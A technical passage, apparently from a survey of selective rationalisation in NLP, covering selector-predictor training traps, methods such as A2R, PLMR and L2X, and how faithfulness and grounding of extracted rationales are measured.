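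In the two-sentence example, always keeping A gives a loss of 1 and always keeping B gives a loss of 2. Because the loss is concave, an even mixture gives at least 1.5. If the mixture's loss is 3, the loss has to rise before training can move from B to A, and gradient descent will not do that. Concavity doesn't guarantee such a rise, since a straight line from 2 down to 1 is also concave. The theorem therefore shows how training can get stuck, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

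Soft attention makes the loss easier to minimise. The predictor receives the whole text, with each sentence scaled by a weight and the weights adding up to one. As long as A has some weight, the predictor keeps learning to use it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the adapted loss is then convex, so every local minimum is a global one, if two main conditions hold. The loss must curve upwards strongly enough as the weights change, and a predictor fitted to one set of weights must not do much worse than the best predictor on nearby sets. They concede that some of these assumptions may be impossible to check in practice.

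However, soft weights make a poor explanation. The loss is usually lowest when both sentences have some weight, because the predictor then has more information. B can also end up with the larger weight even though A is the better evidence.

Their system, A2R (attention-to-rationale), combines the two schemes. The selector outputs one set of weights $\alpha$, which has two uses. An extra predictor, $f_a$, receives the whole text weighted by $\alpha$, while the ordinary predictor $f$ receives only the parts with the largest weights. A term in the loss ties their outputs together:

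$$\text{for } f:\ \min\, L_f + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(f, f_a) \qquad\quad \text{for the selector and } f_a:\ \min\, L_a + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(f, f_a)$$

$L_f$ and $L_a$ are the two predictors' errors on the true labels. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of two distributions lies from their midpoint. It is about 0.10 when $f$ gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and $f_a$ gives it 0.5, and zero when the two probabilities are equal.

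The selector learns from $f_a$'s error rather than $f$'s. If A is informative, $f_a$ can learn this even while the mask leaves A out, and the selector then raises A's weight until A enters the rationale. The divergence term discourages $f_a$ from relying on text outside the rationale. After training, only the selector and $f$ are used. Although $f_a$ helps the student much as a teacher would, it is not a reference classifier, because it learns alongside $f$, shares most of its parameters with $f$, and its decisions are not the ones to be explained.

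Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested A2R on beer reviews in two ways designed to mislead it. The first sentence of a review usually concerns the beer's appearance, so it is almost never the right rationale for aroma or palate. In one test, they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10 to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) before training the full system. In the other, they added a punctuation mark to the start of each training review so that, for instance, 80% of positive reviews began with a comma and 80% of negative ones with a full stop. The mark is a real clue in the data rather than a signal from the selector, but it predicts the label less well than the right sentence does.

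Each cell below gives the result for the standard selector and predictor, then for A2R. F1 combines the share of selected words that annotators marked and the share of marked words that the selector selected.

| Trap | Accuracy (%) | First sentence selected (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 20 epochs on first sentences | 76.8 / 80.0 | 80.5 / 41.5 | 11.0 / 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 epochs | 77.3 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 27.5 | 5.5 / 45.5 |
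| Palate, 20 epochs | 75.6 / 76.7 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Aroma, punctuation clue right 80% of the time | 83.3 / 85.8 | 99.9 / 29.8 | 3.4 / 53.2 |
| Palate, punctuation clue right 75% of the time | 80.0 / 82.8 | 100.0 / 22.0 | 0.6 / 47.9 |

The failure again barely shows in accuracy. In the last row, the standard student chose the wrong sentence in every review, yet its accuracy was less than three points behind. A2R also failed after 20 epochs on palate. In theory, soft attention should escape this failure, but removing the divergence term did not help. Yu, Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that the overtrained predictor was no longer passing back useful gradients.

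On unaltered beer reviews, the gains were smaller. F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but was nearly the same for appearance (72.8 and 72.9). This pattern fits the theory, because the standard student selected sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs of training on aroma or palate, while there was no severe interlocking when it trained on appearance. On film reviews, F1 rose from 24.1 to 34.9.

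### Informative words that the predictor cannot use

A later analysis locates the same trap in the loss function itself. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, split the usual cross-entropy loss into two parts. With $Z$ for the rationale, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat Y$ for the prediction,

$$H_c(Y, \hat Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y \mid Z)\big)$$

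The entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ measures how much doubt about the label remains for an ideal predictor that receives the rationale. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual predictor falls short of that ideal. The selector should minimise the first term, but its training signal is only the sum of the two.

Suppose that 95% of reviews with the rationale "superb" are positive, as are 85% of those with "smiling". The label's entropy is 0.20 given "superb" and 0.42 given "smiling", so "superb" is more informative. If the predictor has learned "smiling" perfectly, its loss on "smiling" is 0.42. If it has never received "superb" and gives both classes a probability of one half, its loss on "superb" is 0.69, of which 0.49 is due to its lack of training on that word. The selector will keep choosing "smiling" because the loss is lower.

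Liu and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary training on beer appearance. After about 100 epochs, each update changed the selection by only about two tokens in a 256-token review. From then on, the rationales and validation accuracy stopped improving, while training accuracy kept rising. The predictor seems to have been memorising details of a very narrow set of rationales.

Liu and colleagues also gave trained predictors the words that annotators had marked in hotel reviews. In some cases the predictors were less accurate with these words than with the ones the selector chose. Liu and colleagues assume the marked words are the most informative, so they attribute the lower accuracy to the predictor's poor fit. That is plausible, but label encoding could produce the same result, since a predictor that has learned a code will do badly on words that don't contain it.

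Both terms can also be low when the selector is using a code. In the punctuation example, a comma means a positive review 92% of the time, so the entropy is only 0.28, and the predictor can learn this rule perfectly. The entropy is low because the selector has encoded the label in its choice of punctuation.

Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by training the predictor on random selections, so that it would learn every possible rationale equally well. They trained the predictor for 300 epochs, then froze it and trained the selector for another 300. This did not work at all, because over 80% of the words in these reviews have nothing to do with appearance and the random selections were therefore mostly noise.

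As a compromise, they perturb the selector's choices during training. They drop each selected word with a probability of 0.3 and replace the dropped words with the same number of random words from the rest of the review. This trains the predictor on rationales close to the current one. F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.0 for appearance, from 65.8 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.2 to 59.9 for palate. It also rose by one to four points on three hotel datasets.

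Even a perfect version of this method would not ground the rationale in a given classifier. Liu and colleagues say they want to explain how a text relates to its label, rather than the output of a specific model.

### Pretrained language models make it worse

In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that a stronger language model can choose worse rationales. On beer aroma, the standard method had an F1 of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network and 44.9 with three layers, but only 32.0 with BERT. Three other methods showed the same pattern. Most of the BERT figures come from another group's experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

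Yuan and colleagues also counted failures in which the prediction was correct but the rationale was close to meaningless. In the loosest version of their stricter setting, a review counted if the selector found at most 20% of the marked words and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. With BERT, 47.7% of test reviews counted as failures. The 30% threshold is rather low, since a sensible phrase such as "but the two leads are superb" would reach it. Raising the threshold to 50% reduced the figure to 12.4%.

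One of their two explanations is that BERT seems to pick up more of what a beer's aspects have in common. When they trained BERT and a recurrent network to predict appearance ratings equally well, BERT was better at predicting aroma and palate without further training. A BERT-based selector trained on appearance labels is therefore more likely to select words about aroma.

The other explanation, which Yuan and colleagues consider the main one, is that BERT's word vectors become too similar as each layer mixes information from the other words into every word's vector. They measured how much the vectors within a text differ by adding up their variances across all dimensions. In BERT and two related models, this sum was much smaller in the final layer than in the others. If "the" and "superb" have nearly the same vector when the selector scores them, it has little basis for preferring "superb".

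Earlier fixes mostly gave the predictor information from the full text, as in distribution matching and in DAR, which uses a module pretrained on whole inputs. Yuan and colleagues do this too, but their method, PLMR, also changes the selector. It uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers, where the vectors are still distinct, as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. Two of the selector's layers also discard irrelevant words. PLMR reached an F1 of 64.0 on aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier BERT-based method they list. Without the full-text training it still reached 59.5, so most of the gain seems to come from the redesigned selector.

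Splitting one network in this way may weaken the guarantee that the prediction depends only on the rationale. Yuan and colleagues write the predictor's input as the masked text, but the predictor is the upper part of a network whose lower part has processed the whole review. If the predictor receives the seventh-layer vectors of the selected words, those vectors contain information from words outside the rationale. For example, the vector for "superb" could contain information about "drags".

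## How grounding, faithfulness and accuracy are measured

A student model that encodes the label in punctuation can be 92% accurate, so accuracy alone can't show whether a rationale explains anything. Researchers also use several other scores, but two tests with the same name can evaluate different models. When interpreting a score, it helps to know which model the researchers ran, what input they gave it and what they compared the result with.

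| Measure | Model queried | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Student | Whole text, of which the predictor receives only the rationale | True label |
| Agreement | Student | Same as for accuracy | Teacher's class for the whole text |
| Sufficiency | Teacher or student | Rationale alone | Same model's confidence in its original prediction |
| Comprehensiveness | Teacher or student | Text without the rationale | Same model's confidence in its original prediction |
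| Overlap with attributions | Selector | Whole text | Words that matter most to the teacher, according to an attribution method |
| Overlap with human marks | Selector | Whole text | Words that people marked |
| Simulatability | A separate model, or a person | New text | Teacher's output for that text |

The table has no row for grounding. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are the closest measures when computed on the teacher, because they measure how the teacher's output changes when words are removed. A score with "grounded" in its name may measure something else, such as the image-based groundedness that Lee and colleagues studied. The average of that score rose from 61.5% to 67.6% when they rewarded models only for correct answers, regardless of what the rationales claimed about the image.

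### Accuracy and agreement

Let $\hat y_f$ be the class that the student predicts from its rationale and $\hat y_h$ the class that the teacher predicts from the whole text. Over a set of test texts with true labels $y$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr(\hat y_f = y), \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr(\hat y_f = \hat y_h)$$

The teacher's own accuracy, $\Pr(\hat y_h = y)$, stays fixed if the teacher is frozen. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) train a classifier together with the network that extracts its rationales, so they also have to check that the classifier doesn't become less accurate.

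With two classes, agreement limits how accurate the student can be. Let $p$ be the teacher's accuracy, $a$ the agreement, and $w$ the share of texts on which the teacher is wrong and the student repeats the error. The student is right when it agrees with a correct teacher, which happens on a share $a - w$ of the texts. It is also right when it disagrees with a wrong teacher, because only one other class is available, and this happens on a share $1 - p - w$. The student's accuracy $s$ is therefore

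$$s = (a - w) + (1 - p - w) = 1 + a - p - 2w$$

The share $w$ can't be negative, and it can't be less than $a - p$, because the student cannot agree with a correct teacher more often than the teacher is correct. Nor can it exceed $a$ or $1 - p$. Putting the smallest and largest possible values of $w$ into the equation gives

$$|a + p - 1| \ \le\ s\ \le\ 1 - |a - p|$$

With two classes, if the teacher is 90% accurate and the student agrees with it on 95% of examples, the student's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%. If they agree on 86%, the range is 76% to 96%. With three or more classes, the student and teacher can disagree and both be wrong. The upper limit stays the same, but the lower limit is $a + p - 1$, where $a$ is the teacher's accuracy and $p$ is the agreement rate, or zero if that is negative.

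Suppose a teacher is right on 90 of 100 film reviews. Student 1 is right on 92 and agrees with the teacher on 86, while Student 2 is right on 89 and agrees on 95. Rearranging the equation gives $w = (1 + a - p - s)/2$, which is 2 reviews for Student 1 and 8 for Student 2. Readers can make the same calculation for any paper on a two-class task that reports both accuracies and the agreement on the same test set.

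| | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right, student agrees | 84 | 87 |
| Teacher right, student differs | 6 | 3 |
| Teacher wrong, student repeats the error | 2 | 8 |
| Teacher wrong, student differs | 8 | 2 |

Someone who wants to replace the teacher should choose Student 1, and someone who wants to audit it should probably start with Student 2. The students agree with the teacher at similar rates on the 90 reviews it classifies correctly, 93% for Student 1 and 97% for Student 2. A student that had learned only from true labels would also agree on most of these reviews if it were accurate. The teacher's 10 errors are the most informative test set, because a student that predicts the true label there must disagree with the teacher. Student 1 agrees with the teacher on 20% of these errors and Student 2 on 80%.

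A student may repeat a teacher's errors without having learned the teacher's habits. Almost any classifier may misclassify a sarcastic review, so the comparison should include a student trained only on labels, to see how many errors it repeats by chance or because the texts are hard. Ten errors are also too few, because the 95% confidence intervals for eight out of ten (about 44% to 97%) and two out of ten (about 3% to 56%) overlap. Collecting 100 errors from a teacher that is right 95% of the time takes about 2,000 texts.

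*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) notes that earlier work on language models' explanations left misclassified examples out of faithfulness tests, but includes them in its own. Even with these examples included, a student could repeat all ten errors while selecting words that the teacher ignored.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To find out whether the teacher depends on the selected words, researchers change the teacher's input. Let $c$ be the class that the teacher predicts from the whole text, and $h_c$ the probability it gives that class. In the plain form that Chan and colleagues use,

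$$\text{sufficiency} = h_c(x) - h_c(m \odot x), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = h_c(x) - h_c\big((1-m) \odot x\big)$$

Suppose the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for a whole review, 0.85 for the rationale alone and 0.30 for the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07, and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, while comprehensiveness should be high. Both values are good here because the rationale alone nearly reproduces the teacher's confidence, and the remaining words would lead the teacher to predict "negative".

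The same subtraction has a different meaning for the student, because the student's usual output is already $f(m \odot x)$. Giving the predictor only the rationale changes nothing, so sufficiency is zero by construction. Comprehensiveness can still vary, but measuring it requires giving the predictor the words outside the rationale, a kind of input it may never have been given in training.

Take again the review with "excellent" and "five stars", where the teacher uses only "excellent" and the student selects "five stars". Suppose the student's predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 with the phrase and 0.05 without it. For the rationale "five stars", the results are:

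| Model queried | Normal output | Rationale alone | Without the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Teacher | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The scores on the student are nearly perfect, while the scores on the teacher are as bad as this teacher allows.

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) describes two common ways to evaluate rationales: deleting words from the original model's input, or training a new classifier on the rationales alone. The new classifier's accuracy indicates how much information about the label the rationales contain, but not which words the original model used. It also can't detect label encoding, because the new classifier will learn the encoding too.

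Raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness are hard to compare between models, because a model that gives 0.80 to the same class for a blank text has little confidence to lose. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore use normalised versions. Write $R$ for the rationale, $x \setminus R$ for the text without it and $0$ for an input made only of zeros. Then

$$\mathrm{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\big(0,\ h_c(x) - h_c(R)\big)$$

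$$\mathrm{NormSuff} = \frac{\mathrm{Suff}(R) - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}, \qquad \mathrm{NormComp} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ h_c(x) - h_c(x \setminus R)\big)}{1 - \mathrm{Suff}(0)}$$

High values are now good for both. If the teacher in the example gives "positive" 0.50 for the blank input, Suff(0) is 0.58 and NormSuff is (0.93 − 0.58)/0.42, or 0.83. The rationale therefore recovers 83% of the confidence that the full text adds to a blank one. NormComp is 0.62/0.42, or 1.48. It is above 1 because the remaining words favour "negative" more than a blank text does. Chrysostomou and Aletras describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, so this review would presumably count as 1.

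Normalised scores are still hard to interpret without a random baseline. Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on reviews from one source and tested explanations of its predictions on reviews from other sources. They averaged the scores over four rationale lengths, from 2% to 50% of the tokens, and included random selections as a baseline. The scores often rose on unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected them to drop. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised sufficiency of 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on film-review sentences. Randomly selected words scored 0.23 and 0.41, so the method's lead over chance fell from 0.09 to 0.04 even though its score rose.

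Some methods did worse than chance. When a model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on grocery reviews, random words had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for words chosen by attention. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method only if it beats the random baseline, and trusting it more the larger the gap. The same comparison makes sense for rationales that a student selects. It also helps account for the odd predictions that a teacher trained on whole texts may make on fragments, since the random selections are fragments too.

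### What a good sufficiency score means

If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, a classifier should do well on texts whose rationales have good sufficiency scores. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), using words that people had marked or labelled. They fine-tuned four small language models on six datasets, including film-review sentences and hate speech. They also trained versions with an extra loss that pushed the model's attention towards the marked words.

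The results went against their expectation. For each model, they chose one task on which the attention training had helped a lot and one on which it had not. They then compared accuracy on the 10% of texts with the worst sufficiency scores, where dropping the other words lowered the model's confidence most, with accuracy on the 10% with the best. The attention-trained BERT was more accurate on the worst-scoring texts, by 62 percentage points on the first task and 15 on the second. The differences were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, 9 and 4 for Pythia, and 1 and −7 for ModernBERT.

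Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how much the other words affect the prediction, not how strong the rationale is in absolute terms. They suggest calling it "contextual impact".

That reading of the score seems right, but part of the evidence for it probably follows from arithmetic. The score is based on the model's confidence in the true label. If removing the other words lowers this confidence by more than 0.5, it was above 0.5 for the full text, so the model was right. If removing them raises it by more than 0.5, it was below 0.5, so with two classes the model was wrong. Texts at the two ends of the scale therefore differ in accuracy almost automatically, at least for the model that produced the scores, and the attention-trained version probably makes many of the same predictions.

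Grounding has to be measured on the teacher's predicted class, and this matters even more when the teacher is wrong. If the review in the worked case is actually negative, the teacher's 0.92 for "positive" is an error, but comprehensiveness for the predicted class is still 0.62. Using the true label instead would give 0.08 − 0.70 = −0.62, which would rank the rationale among the worst even though it accounts well for the teacher's error.

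Two other findings of the study depend less on this choice. Average sufficiency for the same marked words was positive across tasks for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, which means that ModernBERT was often more confident without the rest of the text. A sufficiency score therefore applies to a rationale and a specific model together, and can't be carried over from a student to its teacher. The score also depends on how much text the rationale covers. Several people had marked each hate-speech post, and in all four models the words that at least one person had marked scored better than the words that everyone had marked. Kamp and colleagues see value in keeping the disputed words, but the larger selection may score better simply because it leaves less out.

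### Overlap with attributions and with human marks

A cheaper approach is to compare the student's rationale with another selection of words. If $S$ is the set of selected words and $T$ the target set,

$$P = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of selected words that belong to the target, and $R$ (recall) is the share of the target that the selector found. In the nineteen-word film review, the rationale is "leads are superb" and "left smiling". If a reader marks "superb", "left" and "smiling", precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.75. Now suppose an attribution method, which scores how much each word contributes to a model's output, ranks "thin", "drags", "but", "superb" and "smiling" highest for the teacher. The rationale shares two of these five words, so $F_1$ is 0.4. Five random words would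 have scored 0.26 on average.

Overlap with the teacher's attributions is a reliable measure of grounding only if the attributions are reliable. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) applied seven attribution methods to sentiment analysis and compared the top 10% of tokens from each. The closest pair of methods shared 49% of these tokens, and every other pair shared 30% or less. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of a text, shared 11% to 16% with the other methods, while random tokens would share 10%. A student could therefore overlap well with the teacher according to one method and hardly at all according to another. It seems sensible to check the attributions' sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the teacher before using them as a target.

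Overlap with human marks measures plausibility, as do ratings by people who read the rationales. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) report an unusually thorough study of this kind in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a language model for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The data held 1,573 cases with a violation and as many without, and the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77 on class predictions.

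They explained its predictions with two main methods. MaRC, the mask-optimisation method mentioned earlier, searches for a mask that preserves the prediction when only the rationale remains and changes it when the rationale is removed. ISR tries several attribution methods on each text and picks the one whose selected words change the output most when masked. The last column below gives the F1 of the classifier's predictions from the rationale alone, measured against the court's decisions.

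| Method | NormSuff | NormComp | F1 from rationale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The first and last columns use the same classifier and input but different targets, and a different method scores best in each. The classifier predicted the outcome nearly as well from words chosen by attention as from the full text, but its confidence with those words was no closer to its full-text confidence than with random words. MaRC's high scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness are less impressive than they look, because it optimises masks for those two properties on the same classifier.

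For the legal assessment, one expert selected passages from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. A second expert, who did not know the cases, judged whether the passages from each source supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. ISR's rationales did neither in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's did neither in seven. Many were fragments from the middle of sentences, such as "000 . 8 . on 28". The first expert selected 91 passages, compared with MaRC's 168. The expert's passages were longer on average but contained about a quarter fewer tokens in total.

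The verdicts show that these rationales would not help a lawyer, though ten cases and one judge make a small sample. The rationales could still be faithful, because the classifier may really depend on dates and broken phrases. Alternatively, the search may have found fragments that happen to produce the right output from a classifier that normally uses other evidence. Expert opinion can't distinguish between these explanations because the experts judged the cases, not the classifier.

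Namazov and colleagues also tried to replace the second expert with language models. The best result was 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Predicting the teacher with the help of explanations

Simulatability treats an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Pruthi and colleagues turned this into an automatic test. A second model learns to imitate the teacher from a set of texts and the teacher's predictions, with no true labels. (They call it a student, but it has no selector and reads whole texts, so "learner" avoids confusion.) One version of the learner, $g_E$, also receives the teacher's explanations during training, and another, $g_0$, does not. Both then classify new texts without explanations. The value of the explanations is the gain in agreement:

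$$A(g, h) = \Pr\big(g(x) = h(x)\big), \qquad \text{gain} = A(g_E, h) - A(g_0, h)$$

The learner does not see explanations at test time because it could otherwise read the teacher's prediction off any explanation that encodes it. Encoding the label in explanations for the training texts alone does not help the learner with a new text. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with a deliberately worthless explanation that highlights the first 10% of tokens if the teacher predicts "positive" and the next 10% if it predicts "negative".

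The teacher was a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews with 93.5% accuracy. The table shows how well a BERT learner agreed with the teacher after training on 1,000 reviews. An extra loss during training pushed the learner's attention towards the highlighted words. The other columns show raw sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measured on the teacher.

| Words highlighted | Learner's agreement with the teacher (%) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness |
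|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | | |
| Random | 90.6 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

LIME had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness of all the methods but did not help the learner. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that deletion tests favour LIME because it derives its scores from altered texts like those in the tests. Across all their learners and tasks, the ranking by simulatability correlated moderately (0.39) with the rankings by the other two measures.

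Label codes can sometimes raise agreement on this test. When the learner was a small recurrent network trained on 4,000 reviews, its agreement rose from 71.1% to 77.4% with the label code and to 78.1% with attention. The label code's gain was not statistically significant and almost disappeared with 8,000 reviews.

A bigger problem for measuring grounding is that words can help a learner agree with the teacher even if the teacher didn't rely on them. Since this teacher is usually right, highlighting any words that matter for a film review's sentiment should help. In the experiment where people supplied both the labels and the highlighted words, highlighting raised agreement from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews. The gain in agreement on reviews the teacher gets wrong would be more informative than the overall gain, for the same reason that repeated errors distinguish Student 1 from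 Student 2.

Pruthi and colleagues used errors in this way in an experiment with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker studied 40 reviews with explanations and then guessed the teacher's class for 20 more. Half of the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified. The workers guessed correctly 69% of the time after studying attention-based explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random words. None of the differences were statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that the explanations taught people anything about the teacher.

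A newer way to run such tests uses a large language model to make the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared this with training a learner, using explanations of three language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. In the judge-based test, GPT-5-mini receives a question, the explained model's answer and a second question about the same passage. It predicts the model's second answer, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer. In the other test, a smaller model trains on the explained model's answers, with or without the explanations as an extra training target, and is then tested on whether its answers to new questions match the explained model's.

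The table shows the gains in exact-match accuracy from explanations, in percentage points, for two of the three models. The explanation in the first row is the closest to an extracted rationale because it names the sentence with the largest measured effect on the answer.

| Explanation | Judge, Llama | Judge, Mistral | Learner, Llama | Learner, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
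| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

The two tests give broadly similar results for step-by-step reasoning but different results for highlighted sentences, which help the judge a lot and the learner not at all. Hong and Roth say this is because a judge can use an explanation immediately, while a learner has to find something in many explanations that still holds for new questions.

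The prompts that Hong and Roth print do not give the judge the passage, so an influential sentence from it may help just by supplying facts, perhaps including the answer to the second question. Random sentences also helped, by 4.5 points for Llama, though much less than the influential ones. The gain also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from influential sentences for Llama fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points.

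Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Each model's own reasoning improved the judge's predictions of that model by 18 to 24 points, only 0.4 to 5.0 points more than the other models' reasoning did. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the passage, which helps predict any model that reads the passage competently.

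## Training the student to match the teacher's predictions

The simplest way to use a teacher in training is to make its predictions the student's target. The teacher computes class probabilities from the whole text, the student's predictor computes them from the rationale, and training reduces the gap between the two. If the teacher wrongly classifies a review as positive, training now favors rationales with words that make the review look positive.

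### The loss and its gradient

For one text, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\|\,f(m \odot x)\big) = \sum_c h_c \log \frac{h_c}{f_c}$$

Here $h_c$ is the probability the teacher assigns to class $c$ given the whole text, and $f_c$ is the probability the predictor assigns to it given the rationale. The loss is zero only if the two networks' probabilities match for every class. The penalties for length and scatter are unchanged.

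The divergence equals the cross-entropy $-\sum_c h_c \log f_c$ minus the teacher's entropy. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the divergence, and many papers write the loss that way. Ellinson and colleagues take the same step when they derive the loss for their selector.

Suppose the teacher gives two classes the probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the true class is class 1, and the selector can choose between two rationales, A and B.

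| Rationale | Student's output | Label loss, $-\log f_1$ | Divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| B | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.22 | 0 |

For A, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05), or about 0.14. Training on the label favours A because it leads the student to give the right answer a higher probability, whereas training on the teacher's output favours B because it leads the student to give the same probabilities as the teacher. In the film review with the superb leads, A might be "leads are superb" and "left smiling", while B might also include "drags".

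The gradient shows how this difference reaches the selector. Let $u$ be the log-odds that the predictor gives class 1. With two classes, changing the mask entry for word $t$ affects the losses as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{match}}}{\partial m_t} = (f_1 - h_1)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial m_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial m_t} = (f_1 - 1)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial m_t}$$

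The gradient for the selector's parameters $\theta$ is the sum over all words of each of these derivatives times $\partial m_t / \partial \theta$, which a soft or straight-through mask provides. With the score-function method, the divergence replaces the prediction error in the loss for each mask.

With rationale A, $f_1$ is 0.95. Suppose that $u$ rises at a rate of 2 as the mask value of "superb" increases, and falls at a rate of 1 as the mask value of "drags" increases. The label loss has a gradient of −0.10 for "superb" and 0.05 for "drags", so training on it keeps more of "superb" and less of "drags". The matching loss has gradients of 0.30 and −0.15, so training on it keeps less of "superb" and more of "drags", which makes the student less certain.

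This calculation uses only the number $h_1$ from the teacher. It has no term for how $h_1$ would change if a word were removed from the text, so the selector learns which words help the predictor imitate the teacher's output. The selector can learn only indirectly which words affect the teacher, from how the output varies between texts.

### Learning to Explain

Chen and colleagues reached the same loss from information theory. Their method, L2X, looks for the $k$ words that carry the most information about the class the teacher will give. Let $Y$ be a class drawn from the teacher's probabilities and $X_S$ the selected words. The mutual information between them measures how much knowing the words reduces the uncertainty about the class:

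$$I(X_S; Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_S)\big] + H(Y)$$

If the teacher predicts both classes equally often, $H(Y)$ is 0.69 nats. If each rationale makes one of the teacher's classes 90% likely, 0.33 nats of uncertainty remain, so the rationales carry 0.37 nats of information about the teacher's prediction.

The difficulty is $P(Y \mid X_S)$, which is the teacher's average output over all texts that contain the selected words. Nobody can compute it for every possible selection. L2X uses the predictor's output instead, which gives a lower bound:

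$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X_S)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_Y(X_S)\big]$$

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the correct probabilities and the predictor's. Training adjusts both networks to increase the right-hand side, which for a given text is $\sum_c h_c \log f_c$, the negative of the cross-entropy above. L2X therefore needs only texts and the teacher's outputs for them.

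To pick $k$ words, L2X makes $k$ separate draws from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution over the text's words. Each draw is a vector with most of its weight on one word, and the mask gives each word its largest value across the vectors. If three draws land on "superb", "smiling" and "superb", the mask keeps only two words. Fixing the number of draws limits the length without a penalty term, but the limit is the same for every text. After training, the selector ranks the words by score and keeps the top $k$. This takes one pass through the network for each text, whereas methods such as LIME run the original model thousands of times.

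*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain models by removing features, describes L2X as implicitly training a surrogate (the student) to match the original model. It adds that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the original model outputs the true probabilities of the label and the student outputs the correct probabilities given the selected words. Few classifiers meet the first condition. When a classifier doesn't, the loss still trains the student to imitate it, but the result may not show which words are most informative about the true label.

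The test of L2X described earlier used ten-word rationales from film reviews. Chen and colleagues also tried single sentences and image patches:

| Teacher | Selector keeps | Teacher gives the same class (%) | People guess the teacher's class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 10 words | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 1 sentence | 84–85 | 77.4 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 image patches | 95.8 | Not tested |

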